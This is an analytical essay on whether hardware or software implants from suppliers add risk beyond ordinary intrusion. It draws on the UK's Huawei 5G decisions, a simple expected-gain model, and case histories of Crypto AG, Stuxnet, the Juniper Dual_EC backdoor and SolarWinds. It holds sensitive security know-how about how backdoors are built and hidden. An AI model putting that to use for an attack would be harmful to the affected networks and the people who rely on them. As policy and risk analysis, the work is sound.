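On 14 July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, expected the policy change to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

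The NCSC's different treatment of older and newer equipment is the best evidence that its January judgement depended on inspection. Both came from the same company, under the same Chinese law, and the same state might want to misuse either. The NCSC was willing to keep managing the risk from equipment that predated the sanctions, including 5G equipment, because it understood those products. It would not do so for 5G products that Huawei had redesigned, because it might never be able to tell what was in them. It did not suggest that the redesigned products were more likely to contain an implant.

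But the NCSC also expected shortages to affect Huawei's supplies within three to twelve months, and further sanctions might have stopped the company from maintaining what it had already sold. These problems would have given operators good reason to avoid Huawei even without any concern about Chinese spying. Much of the assurance that Britain lost in 2020 was about how well Huawei's equipment was made. Martin described the specific reason for the exclusion as "a general quality point", meaning that Huawei could no longer meet Britain's new security standards.

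The NCSC was also prepared to accept fibre broadband equipment that it might not be able to inspect properly. Excluding Huawei from fibre broadband would have left operators with one established supplier, Nokia, and the NCSC judged this a greater danger than Huawei's presence. It therefore let operators keep buying Huawei equipment for a short transitional period, even though it could not guarantee that it could manage the risk from the redesigned equipment.

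Politics also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. In *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Conrad Prince and James Sullivan described how China's reputation in Britain had collapsed within a few months over the coronavirus and Hong Kong. But they thought the technical advice was about Huawei's ability to function as a supplier, and that officials had not revised their assessment of China's intentions or of what China could do through the company. Ministers did go further than the published advice in one respect, by ordering the removal of existing 5G equipment, for which Martin believed there was still "a viable path" to providing assurance.

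The NCSC had considered and rejected the more drastic option of removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks. Replacing so much equipment quickly would have been "perilous", it wrote, and would have left operators almost unable to improve their defences against broader cyber threats, which it still regarded as the most significant risk, as it had in January. In the autumn it repeated that the existing equipment was manageable and saw no reason to speed up the removal, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei’s overall security practices*. However, it would no longer vouch for Huawei's new products.

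Excluding Huawei also created a security risk, because it left Britain with only two suppliers of mobile radio equipment. Martin called this an uncomfortable position. In 2024 an independent Advisory Council on the telecoms supply chain was still warning that relying on so few vendors made British networks more vulnerable to disruption and cyber attack.

### Is a supplier's access a different kind of danger?

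Critics had attacked the British approach well before the sanctions. A report from RUSI, which later published Prince and Sullivan, called it naive at best and irresponsible at worst to assume that China would not try to exploit Huawei's role in critical infrastructure. Martin rejected the charge of naivety in his Brussels speech. The criticism seems misdirected, since his agency had planned on the assumption that China might try. A stronger objection is that its plans would not work.

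Bulazel and colleagues made that objection in Lawfare in April 2019. They argued that a supplier already has the access that an outside attacker has to gain. It can control and update its devices remotely, and a hostile supplier could use them to reach other computers or to disguise where an attack came from. Encrypting the traffic would protect the content of messages, but not the record of who contacted whom and when. They also doubted that any inspection could reliably detect tampered hardware, because examining a chip often destroys it and a dishonest manufacturer could tamper with only a tiny fraction of the chips it shipped.

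Their best example of the power of updates is DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster that in 2001 wanted to disable the pirated cards people were using to watch its channels for free. The pirates studied each software update and found ways around it, so DirecTV sent out a hidden function in pieces, across several dozen updates over two months. It activated the function a week before the Super Bowl, permanently destroying the pirated cards and leaving the legitimate ones working. No state was involved, and a smart card is far simpler than a base station, but the pirates were skilled and examined the updates as they arrived, and they still missed what the pieces would do together.

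Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a researcher at a Berlin think tank, shared much of this pessimism about inspection but reached a different conclusion. In *Kontrolle ist besser* (2019), he argued that nobody can prove that millions of lines of code contain no hidden vulnerability, and that each software update makes an earlier inspection less informative. But he thought European networks were already insecure, with or without Huawei. If China wanted to eavesdrop on a network, he said, it would do so whatever equipment the operator used. In *5G vs. National Security*, he recommended that European governments reduce the risks through regulation whether or not they banned Chinese manufacturers.

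Both arguments are persuasive about inspection, but they differ on whether a supplier can do anything that a capable intruder can't. Bulazel and colleagues show that a supplier's access is easier to get and harder to remove than an intruder's. They go too far in calling mitigation impossible, because keeping a supplier out of the core and limiting its share of the network would reduce the damage even if every inspection failed. Kleinhans is right that a determined state has other ways to eavesdrop, but that does not settle whether a supplier's access adds a risk of disruption.

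Healey was more worried about disruption. Although he accepted that Huawei's code was bad enough to make a hidden backdoor unnecessary, he wanted the company kept out of critical American networks. His worst case was a "kill switch" that would let equipment work normally for years, then disable it when a crisis over Taiwan made war with the United States likely. Nobody had found a backdoor, but that might only mean there had not yet been a reason to use it. This argument is hard to refute, which is a weakness as well as a strength, because the same could be said of any supplier whose government might one day become an enemy.

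The kill switch also raises a difficulty for the NCSC's scoring. Healey thought that China could use it only once, and an attack that works only once scores badly for repeatability. Repeatability matters to a spy who wants to listen in for years, but it may not matter to a state preparing for a single war. Such a state may also care less about discovery if it comes after the attack has succeeded. Martin told MPs that disruption was less probable than espionage but more serious, so a method poorly suited to everyday spying could still account for a good part of the expected harm.

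Prince and Sullivan thought it "rather fanciful" that the limited role planned for Huawei in January would have let China turn off British telecoms at will. They were probably right about the country as a whole, since Huawei would have been outside the core and below the cap. But the January restrictions would not have ruled out the disruption of a third of a network for a few days, which might be enough for a state in a crisis.

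## When does an extra way in raise the attacker's expected gain?

Suppose a hostile state wants to cut off our town's water and power, which would cause a loss of L. It can try every ordinary route it knows, and the chance that at least one of them works is P. If the town's new inverters contain an implant, the state can try that too, and the chance that it works is q. The implant changes the outcome only if it works and all the ordinary routes fail, so added risk is the chance of that combination multiplied by the loss. If the implant's success has nothing to do with whether the ordinary routes succeed, then:

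added risk = q × (1 − P) × L

The values used with this formula are illustrations, not estimates. Let q be 0.6. In a town as poorly defended as ours, P might be 0.95. The state would then succeed 95% of the time without the implant and 98% with it, so the implant adds 0.03 of the loss. In a better-defended town, where P is 0.30, the implant would raise the state's chance of success from 30% to 72%, adding 0.42 of the loss, or 14 times as much.

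So the sceptics are right about our town if the implant and the ordinary routes are otherwise alike. But the added risk is small only because the town is already in so much danger. Even with an implant, the better-defended town is less likely to lose its water than ours.

The size of the loss matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, adding 0.03 to the chance of a £1 billion blackout adds £30 million of expected harm, while adding 0.42 to the chance of a £10 million water failure adds £4.2 million.

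### Substitutes and complements

If either the implant or the remote login would be enough for the attack, they are what economists call substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable. But the state might need the login to find out which inverters supply the pumping station, and the implant to switch them off. The two are then complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable. In that case the implant adds P × q, which is 0.57 in our town and 0.18 in the better-defended one, so poor security makes the implant more valuable.

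The attack trees that the NCSC used to analyse British telecoms make the same distinction. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, gave the example of a burglar who can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or having installed it improperly. The last method is in effect an implant. Any one method is enough, so the cost of opening the safe is that of the cheapest method. When an attack needs several steps, their costs add up.

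An extra way in that is useless now can become the cheapest one if the defences change. The sceptical argument applies the rule for alternatives, by which a more expensive method is pointless if the burglar can bribe somebody who knows the combination for $20,000. Schneier also recalculated the tree for an owner who pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest attack then costs $60,000, and is presumably hiring thugs to make threats. If the burglar could arrange for the safe to be installed improperly for $40,000, that method would be useless before the pay rise and the cheapest way in afterwards.

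Looking only for the cheapest method also ignores the chance that it fails. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues accounted for this by estimating both what an attack costs and how likely it is to succeed, for an attacker seeking a gain. A state with a cheap but unreliable route may pay for a second one in case the first fails.

A second route helps the attacker less if the same defence would block both. Suppose the town's engineers respond to an intrusion by disconnecting the whole solar field from the internet, and the implant needs a signal from outside. Then q should be the chance that the implant works after the ordinary routes have failed. If this lowers q from 0.6 to 0.2, the amount the implant adds in the better-defended town falls from 0.42 to 0.14.

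Even with that correction, the formula describes only one attack on one site and assumes that every way in is equally useful once it works. An implant can differ from an ordinary route in its timing, scale, reach, persistence, exclusivity and deniability, and these differences can change the answer substantially.

### Access on the right day

P may be much lower on the day the state wants to attack than it was the month before. If the town's engineers install emergency patches and change the passwords as a crisis develops, P might fall from 0.95 to 0.40. The same implant would then add 0.36 instead of 0.03.

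A similar problem arises in assessing AI models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open-weight models increase the danger of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They called this increase marginal risk, which means the same as added risk here. In their framework, the analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then examines the evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how defences might adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They judged six of the seven earlier studies they examined to be incomplete.

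Their own results also depended on timing. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk from using open-weight models to find software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Attackers now use AI agents to carry out most of an intrusion, so somebody would have to recheck those assumptions. An estimate of P for a water utility can go out of date just as quickly.

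There is a good argument that emergency patching would not reduce P much. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A lone attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. A government tests for 10 million hours and finds many, but probably not that one, because different testers find different bugs. Anderson put the government's chance of having found the attacker's bug at 10%. His figures imply about 1%, since 10 million hours is 1% of a billion, and the lower chance makes his argument stronger.

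This supports a high P for a patient attacker in ordinary times, but in a crisis engineers can disconnect the remote login, which blocks every attack that depends on it, including attacks through flaws they haven't found. Anderson's result also depends on testing being scarce. The government would need around 700 million hours of testing for an even chance of finding the attacker's bug, and AI models that search code for flaws could make that much testing practical.

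### Access that lasts

A state that expects to wait for a crisis also cares how long its access will last. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled when to use a method of attack that may stop working once it is used. They defined stealth as the chance that the method will still work next year if the state uses it now, and persistence as the chance that it will still work next year if the state does not use it.

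In the main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Stealth is half of persistence, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. If persistence is 0.1, the state should use the method immediately, however low the stakes, and the method is worth 3.66. If persistence is 1, the state should wait until the stakes reach 4, and the method is worth 7.69.

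The most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, so Axelrod and Iliev also considered stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these stakes, their formula gives a value of about 11 for the least persistent method and 32 for the most persistent. Healey's "kill switch", which could lie unused for years and then work once in a war, has every feature that makes waiting worthwhile in their model.

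But an accidental flaw can also give lasting access. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. A state that finds an accidental flaw and tells nobody might therefore keep its access for a long time. Anderson explained why an intelligence agency would be tempted to keep a flaw secret. Reporting a flaw in Windows would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency operate against 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

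An implant is therefore likely to outlast a stolen password by a wide margin and a secret flaw by a smaller one. Its advantage may be growing, because the browser figures predate AI tools that can search for the same flaws. An attacker who relies on an unpatched flaw also tends to lose access sooner when the victim installs updates promptly, whereas a manufacturer could preserve its own implant through each update.

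### Hitting many sites at once

Suppose the state wants to attack 100 sites and has a 0.9 chance of entering each by ordinary means, independently of the others. It can expect to enter 90. If all the sites also share an implant that has a 0.6 chance of working everywhere and a 0.4 chance of working nowhere, the expected number rises only to 96.

If the state needs to hit all 100 on the same day, however, the implant raises its chance of success from about 0.003% to 60%. The lower figure is the chance of doing it by ordinary means, which is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times.

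Few attacks would need to disable every site. If disabling 80 would bring down a grid, ordinary means would succeed more than 99.9% of the time and the implant would add almost nothing. If the state needed to disable 95, ordinary means would succeed about 6% of the time, and the implant would raise that to about 62%. The argument from scale is therefore persuasive only for attacks that fail if a handful of sites keep working.

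The gain from an implant also depends on the sites having separate weaknesses, because organisations that all make the same mistake already give an attacker much of what a shared implant would. The Polish wind and solar farms had similar gateways, and some may have shared passwords. If a single stolen login had a 90% chance of opening all 100 sites and otherwise opened none, the state could hit them all 90% of the time without an implant and 96% of the time with one.

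An implant can also make a large attack cheaper. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises when the number of victims doubles, from attacks whose cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. An implant in a widely sold product is mostly scalable, because the manufacturer delivers it to every customer. Intrusions that need a skilled person at each site are not scalable, although AI agents are reducing the difference.

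Herley pointed out that scalable attacks are hard to hide because they reach so many people. While an implant is dormant, there is no attack for its victims to notice, but an inspector who finds it in one device can warn everyone who bought the same model.

The owners of the 100 sites may also have put very different amounts of effort into security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) describes an attacker who targets internet users in bulk as facing the sum of their efforts, not only the weakest defence. A state that needs all 100 sites faces an even harder task, because the best-defended site can make the attack fail. A shared implant might let the state bypass the owners' separate defences.

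Herley's work is a less certain guide to which sites a state would choose. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that attacks requiring work on each victim are profitable only against people of unusually high value, which helps explain why most people with poor security escape harm. Years without an attack on our town are therefore not evidence that P, the chance of success if the state tries, is low. But Herley was writing about criminals who need to make money, and a state might spend heavily to attack a small utility that supplies a naval base.

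### From a foothold to the pumps

To cut off the water, the state may have to spread from its foothold to the computers that run the pumps. Let s be the chance that it manages this, whichever way it got in. An implant that provides only a foothold then adds q × (1 − P) × s, again as a share of the loss.

| Edge of the network | Interior | Chance of success without the implant | Added by the implant |
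|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (P = 0.95) | Weak (s = 0.8) | 0.760 | 0.024 |
| Weak (P = 0.95) | Strong (s = 0.1) | 0.095 | 0.003 |
| Strong (P = 0.30) | Weak (s = 0.8) | 0.240 | 0.336 |
| Strong (P = 0.30) | Strong (s = 0.1) | 0.030 | 0.042 |

The implant is less valuable to the state when a network is weak at the edge, because the state has other ways in, and more valuable when the interior is weak, because a foothold leads further. "Easy to break into" could mean either, so that description alone isn't enough to tell whether an implant matters. The implant adds most to the attacker's expected gain where an organisation has guarded its perimeter well but built few barriers behind it.

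Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares defences to the walls of a city. The city's safety depends on the lowest point if there is one wall of uneven height, but on the highest wall if there are several. The ordinary routes resemble low points in the outer wall, where raising one does little good while another stays low. Barriers inside the network resemble further walls, and a foothold gets the attacker past only the first. Varian's results about effort concern how people who share a system divide the work of protecting it, so they do not carry over to implants, but the comparison explains the pattern in the table.

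An implant can add much more when it is already in the equipment the attacker wants to control. An inverter controls power equipment directly, so a state that can operate it may not need to spread through the network. The state then succeeds if the implant works, or if it gets in by an ordinary route and spreads. The implant raises its chance of success by q × (1 − P × s). With a weak edge and a strong interior, that is 0.54, compared with 0.003 for an implant that provides only a foothold. The easy remote login hardly reduces the implant's value, because it seldom leads to the equipment. For a state that wants to disrupt a service, this is the most important exception to the sceptical argument.

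### Judging implants one at a time

Suppose the town buys pump controllers from a second suspect supplier, and these also contain an implant. If each implant independently has a 0.6 chance of working and either would be enough for the attack, the first adds 0.03 to the state's chance of success while P is 0.95, and the second adds only 0.012. An official who assessed each purchase as it came up might reasonably approve both. But if the town later improves its security until P is 0.30, the state will still have an 89% chance of success, compared with 30% if the town had bought neither product.

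Researchers have worried about the same mistake in assessing AI models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept, as the sceptics do here, that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already easy to get elsewhere. But they warn that small increases over successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open-weight release only with the developer's previous one.

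One remedy is to set the baseline first. For crimes such as ransomware attacks on small companies, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk without significant use of AI, then the increase when all the attackers use it fully. The town could similarly compare its risk with both suspect products to its risk with neither, at the level of security it expects to reach.

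That still requires a value for q, and a buyer usually doesn't know whether there is an implant. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of. The framework also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, just as the formula here leaves out what the town gains from cheaper equipment.

### Who else can use it, and who gets the blame

The formula treats the victim's loss and the attacker's gain as results of the same event, but one can rise while the other falls. If an implant isn't exclusive to the state that placed it, criminals may find it and use it too. The victim's expected loss then rises, while the state's expected gain may fall, because a clumsy criminal could prompt the victim to remove the implant before the state needs it. Criminals could also use the implant against the state's own utilities if those utilities bought the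 same product.

*Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) compares weaknesses in encryption by how useful they would be to a saboteur. The properties it considers include exclusivity, which it calls control, and plausible deniability. Two of its examples suggest that it is hard to have both. Between 2006 and 2008, a maintainer's apparent mistake in one version of the encryption library OpenSSL made its random numbers easy to guess. A saboteur could have blamed such a flaw on an honest engineer, but anybody could exploit it. Only someone who knows a secret constant can exploit the suspected NSA backdoor in a standard for generating random numbers, but a flaw restricted in this way is much harder to explain as an accident.

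An implant might still be deniable in another sense, if investigators could prove that it was deliberate but not who ordered it. Deniability reduces what the state stands to lose if somebody finds the implant, though it does not make the implant more likely to work.

### When would a state decide against an implant?

Herley's condition for a criminal is that the average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed all the costs. A state can apply the same test to an implant, using only the extra gain that the implant brings. Let G be the value of a successful attack to the state, K the cost of building and maintaining the implant, r the chance of exposure, and X the damage that exposure would do to the state. The implant is worth building if:

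q × (1 − P) × G > K + r × X

If G is 100, K is 5, r is 0.1 and X is 100, the total cost is 15. Against our town, where P is 0.95, the implant brings an expected gain of only 3, so a rational state would not build it. Against the better-defended town, the expected gain is 42, so a rational state would build it. The gain exceeds the cost only when P is below 0.75. This is consistent with the NCSC's view that a backdoor was a poor choice for attacking British telecoms, where other methods were easier.

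A future crisis is harder to judge. If P would fall to 0.40 in a crisis, the implant would be worth 36 then. But if the chance of a crisis is only one in four, and the state would not attack otherwise, the expected gain is 9 and the state would still decide against the implant.

A state that controls the supplier has lower costs because it doesn't have to break into a factory or bribe an employee, and the manufacturer's staff already know how the product works. Schneier and colleagues consider how many people must know about a weakness, possibly in different organisations, and what resources are needed to maintain it. An order to a compliant manufacturer could keep both small. If K falls to 1 and r to 0.05, the total cost is 6, and the implant becomes worth building even for an uncertain crisis.

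Controlling the supplier can also increase the state's loss if the implant is discovered. If discovery would destroy the manufacturer's exports, X might rise from 100 to 200. The total cost would then be 11, and the state would again decide against the implant. The experts who doubted that Huawei would build backdoors made essentially this argument. It is weaker when war is close, because a state that expects to lose those exports anyway has less to lose from discovery.

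Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender adds the defender's response. The attacker gives up if its costs, relative to what it stands to gain, are higher than the defender's. Reducing those costs can therefore attract an attacker who would otherwise have stayed away. But the model assumes that both sides are contesting the same defence, so it fits ordinary intrusions better than an implant, which the defender may not know to guard against.

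A state that controls a supplier can also leave the product clean for years, then order the manufacturer to add the hidden function in an update when a crisis approaches. Until then, inspectors have nothing to find and the state commits almost no resources. The plan could fail if operators stop installing updates as relations worsen, or if the manufacturer needs more time than the crisis allows. But a state that rationally decides against an implant today can still change its mind later, which would be hard without influence over the supplier.

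## What have known implants given states that ordinary intrusion did not?

Intelligence agencies almost never publish figures on how much an implant gained them over other methods. One estimate is public because journalists obtained internal American and German histories of an operation. In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted. Without a supply of rigged cipher machines, it would have read about 29% or less.

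The machines came from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. Four later cases are also well documented, but none includes such a direct comparison: the Stuxnet sabotage program, a backdoor in Juniper's firewalls, the tampered SolarWinds update, and a backdoor in the free software package XZ Utils.

### Crypto AG: owning the supplier

Governments bought Crypto AG's machines to protect their diplomatic and military messages. On 4 June 1970 the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $7 million, and eight days later passed half the shares to the CIA, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. A chain of trustees and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners from nearly all the staff. More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to DW's *How did US and Germany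 spy on world leaders?*

The implant was a weakness in the cipher's mathematics. The company's electronic machines scrambled each message with a long stream of apparently random bits. The NSA designed versions whose stream looked random but had enough hidden regularity that a codebreaker with knowledge of the design and enough computing power could recover the message. Apart from one voice device, the machines did not transmit their own keys. An inspector would have found a cipher that was weaker than it looked, but no extra function.

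Under an earlier, more limited agreement in 1960, the CIA paid the founder, Boris Hagelin, $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, and he agreed not to sell his secure machines to certain countries. That kept those customers on equipment the NSA could already break. Once electronic machines arrived and the NSA was designing the ciphers, the agencies could supply a weak cipher to almost any customer they chose.

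The operation paid for itself for years because its victims were paying for it, so the implant's cost (K in the last section) was negative. The company's turnover more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, and by about 1980 it held $20 million in cash. The BND used much of its share to finance other operations.

*Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) reports that before Hagelin's company was bought, many at the NSA thought ordinary codebreaking would be enough. They believed the purchase was unnecessary because most of Hagelin's customers were not sophisticated enough to secure their communications anyway. Plenty of evidence supported this view. Turkey, for example, used a French system that is unbreakable if the tapes of random keys are never reused, but it ran its tapes in a loop. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) reports that this mistake let many outsiders, including the Dutch, read Turkey's internal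 messages.

The NSA's sceptics were right about the machines of the 1960s but wrong about their replacements, where the implant kept traffic readable as ordinary methods became less effective. By the end of the 1970s, the agency was reading 82% of the traffic from Hagelin's older mechanical machines and 96% from the electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced. Crypto Museum estimates that without the operation, the figure for the electronic machines would probably have been closer to 7%, the NSA's success rate against new machines from Gretag, a competitor the agencies did not control.

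The 1977 estimate implies that ordinary methods would have left at least 71% of all intercepted messages unread, and that the rigged machines made about two-fifths of those readable. This is a large gain, but the percentages don't measure how important the messages were. They also come from the agencies' own histories, which Jacobs thinks give the operation too much credit in places. For example, according to a BND document, French investigators had proof of Iran's part in a 1991 assassination in Paris because Iran had used Crypto AG machines. But a Dutch intelligence source told Jacobs that the Iranians had enciphered those messages by hand, and that several countries' codebreakers had read them.

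Other results are better established. In 1988 the operation yielded 19,000 decrypted Iranian messages, 80–90% of the country's traffic. During the American invasion of Panama in 1989, it revealed that Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican embassy. According to National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020), the South American dictatorships that worked together to hunt down their opponents under Operation Condor also used the machines. This raises questions about how much the US government knew of their crimes.

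The weaknesses needed constant upkeep, because customers and honest employees kept finding them. Italy and Egypt complained in 1976, and the Argentine navy in 1979. A Crypto AG engineer, Jürg Spörndli, found he could break the company's best-selling line with just 100 characters of the original message. The NSA had to rush out a replacement cipher, which resisted that attack but was considerably harder for the NSA to break. When Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired a device used by the Syrian army, the NSA could no longer read the Syrian traffic.

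The secret also spread beyond its owners when the BND gave details of the ciphers to Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France, its partners in the Maximator alliance. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain couldn't read messages from Argentina's machines, and a Dutch specialist went to GCHQ to explain how they worked. Argentina learned during the war that somebody was reading its messages. It couldn't replace its machines in time, so it began changing the keys every hour instead of every three days. This ordinary good practice made the codebreaking much harder, even with the implant in place.

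Discovery did less damage than one might expect. After the war Argentina demanded an explanation, and the company's mathematician, who was working with the agencies, blamed insecure voice scramblers and insisted that nobody had broken the cipher machines. The Argentines accepted this and kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing of the operation. The BND paid a million dollars for his release, and Bühler then told the press that the machines were rigged. Swiss federal police investigated and examined the machines but found no evidence.

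The affair frightened the BND, which also had to consider its European partners and make up for falling profits, and in 1994 the CIA became Crypto AG's sole owner. By then Swiss intelligence had found out. It started collecting customer lists and technical details so that it could break the ciphers too, according to the parliamentary inquiry report *Fall Crypto AG* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, 2020). It did not tell the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (Electrospaces, 2020). The company was liquidated in 2018, and journalists published the story in February 2020.

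### Stuxnet: reaching a plant with no internet connection

The control computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz were not on the internet, so an outsider could not have logged in even with a stolen password. The Stuxnet program could travel on USB drives, which contractors may have carried in. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged a role.

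Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in thousands of fast, fragile centrifuges. Stuxnet altered the Siemens controllers that ran them, but only if it found the particular arrangement of equipment used at Natanz. *Stuxnet analysis*, by Ralph Langner, a control systems specialist who studied the program for three years, describes it as aimed at one target. An early version closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges, and a later one changed their speed. During the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the plant appeared to its operators to be running normally.

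In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. These machines often failed, but Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that more had broken than expected and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, estimated that the operation set Iran's programme back by two years. That estimate may be too high, since Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing during 2010.

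Stuxnet was certainly expensive to develop, though no reliable public figure exists for its cost. The later version used four zero-days and digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Langner thought the builders must have tested the pressure attack on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, and that well over half the development cost went into hiding the sabotage.

Stuxnet partly supports both sides of the dispute, because it needed ordinary routes as well as an implant. It spread partly through accidental flaws in Windows, and people carried it into the plant, which was not connected to the internet. Its hidden changes to the controllers then damaged centrifuges for months while the engineers blamed their own equipment, which an intruder working by hand could hardly have achieved. Air strikes could have destroyed the centrifuges faster, but Iran would have known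 who was responsible.

The builders tried to contain the program by letting it copy itself from each infected USB drive to only three computers and setting it to stop spreading in June 2012, but it still escaped. In June 2010 a small Belarusian security company found it while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. By that September it had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Anyone could now study it, and criminals soon began using one of its zero-days.

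### Juniper: somebody changes the lock

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American manufacturer, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments used these firewalls to run VPNs, encrypted links between their offices. One piece let an eavesdropper decrypt the VPN traffic, and the other let anyone who knew a secret password log in as an administrator.

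The first depended on Dual_EC, the American standard random-number generator with the suspected NSA backdoor. Encryption needs random numbers because an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual_EC makes its numbers from two fixed points, A and B, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but finding that number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of s × B as its random number and uses s × A to make its next secret.

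This is safe if nobody knows how the two points are related. But whoever chooses them can first pick a secret number d and set A = d × B. Multiplying the output by d then gives

d × (s × B) = s × (d × B) = s × A

which reveals the generator's next secret and therefore every number that follows. Because the generator holds back 16 bits of each output, the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

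Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. Juniper adopted the generator the following year but replaced the official value of B with its own. It said it passed the output through a second generator, which would have made the trick useless. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, found that a programming error had caused the software to skip the second generator. The same release had also lengthened a random number that the firewalls send unencrypted at the start of a connection, from 20 bytes to 32, enough for the attack to work well. Checkoway's team could not tell whether any of this was deliberate.

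In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's code and replaced B with another value, presumably one for which the intruder knew d. The intruder could then decrypt any VPN traffic it intercepted from firewalls running the altered software, or record the traffic and decrypt it later. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Juniper had traced the change to a group it believed was working for the Chinese government, and that the Pentagon had required Dual_EC for some contracts. Juniper had told members of Congress only that it added the generator at a customer's request.

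Nobody has shown that the NSA knew the secret behind Juniper's original value, so the common claim that China took over an American backdoor goes slightly further than the evidence. But the case does show a limit to exclusivity. A secret number protects an implant from somebody who only studies it, but not from somebody who can edit the product and replace the original value with one whose secret they know. The 2012 intruder had to alter only a few lines of code to do this, because others had already spent years putting the mechanism into the firewalls.

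Nobody has published what the intruder read. Ordinary intrusion could have worked against any one customer, since an attacker who breaks into a firewall can copy the traffic that passes through it, much as Salt Typhoon did with telecoms routers. But the attacker would have had to break in again for each customer, leaving traces each time. The altered constant gave customers nothing to notice, and it lasted for three years until Juniper reviewed its own code. The secret password was much less exclusive. Within hours of getting the repaired software, researchers compared it with the old version and recovered the password, and after that any criminal who found an unpatched firewall could use it.

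### SolarWinds: 18,000 doors, about 100 used

The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, software that administrators use to monitor their networks. In 2019, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into the company's systems, and in February 2020 they arranged for a backdoor to be added to Orion while SolarWinds was building its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine and began distributing them in March, and up to 18,000 customers installed one.

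The hackers used very few of the backdoors they had planted. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the campaign's victims, and SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers had used the backdoor against fewer than 100 of its customers, well under 1% of those who had it. Each further intrusion needed skilled people and increased the chance that somebody would notice, so the update's wide reach was useful mainly because it let the hackers choose their targets. These included the Treasury and the Justice Department, where the hackers read email.

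Brandon Wales, then the acting head of CISA, gave the best available measure of how many of these victims the hackers could have reached without the implant. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in January 2021 that about 30% of the government and business victims linked to the campaign had no direct connection to SolarWinds. He agreed that it was a mistake to think of the whole operation as the SolarWinds campaign. CISA's alerts describe the hackers guessing passwords and using badly protected administrator accounts.

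This figure counts only the routes the hackers used, so some of the other 70% might still have been breached through a guessed password if Orion had contained no backdoor. The security company Volexity described an American think tank that the same hackers entered three times. They were inside for several years before Volexity removed them, and they then returned through a flaw in the email server. They used the SolarWinds backdoor only the third time, after ordinary methods had already worked twice.

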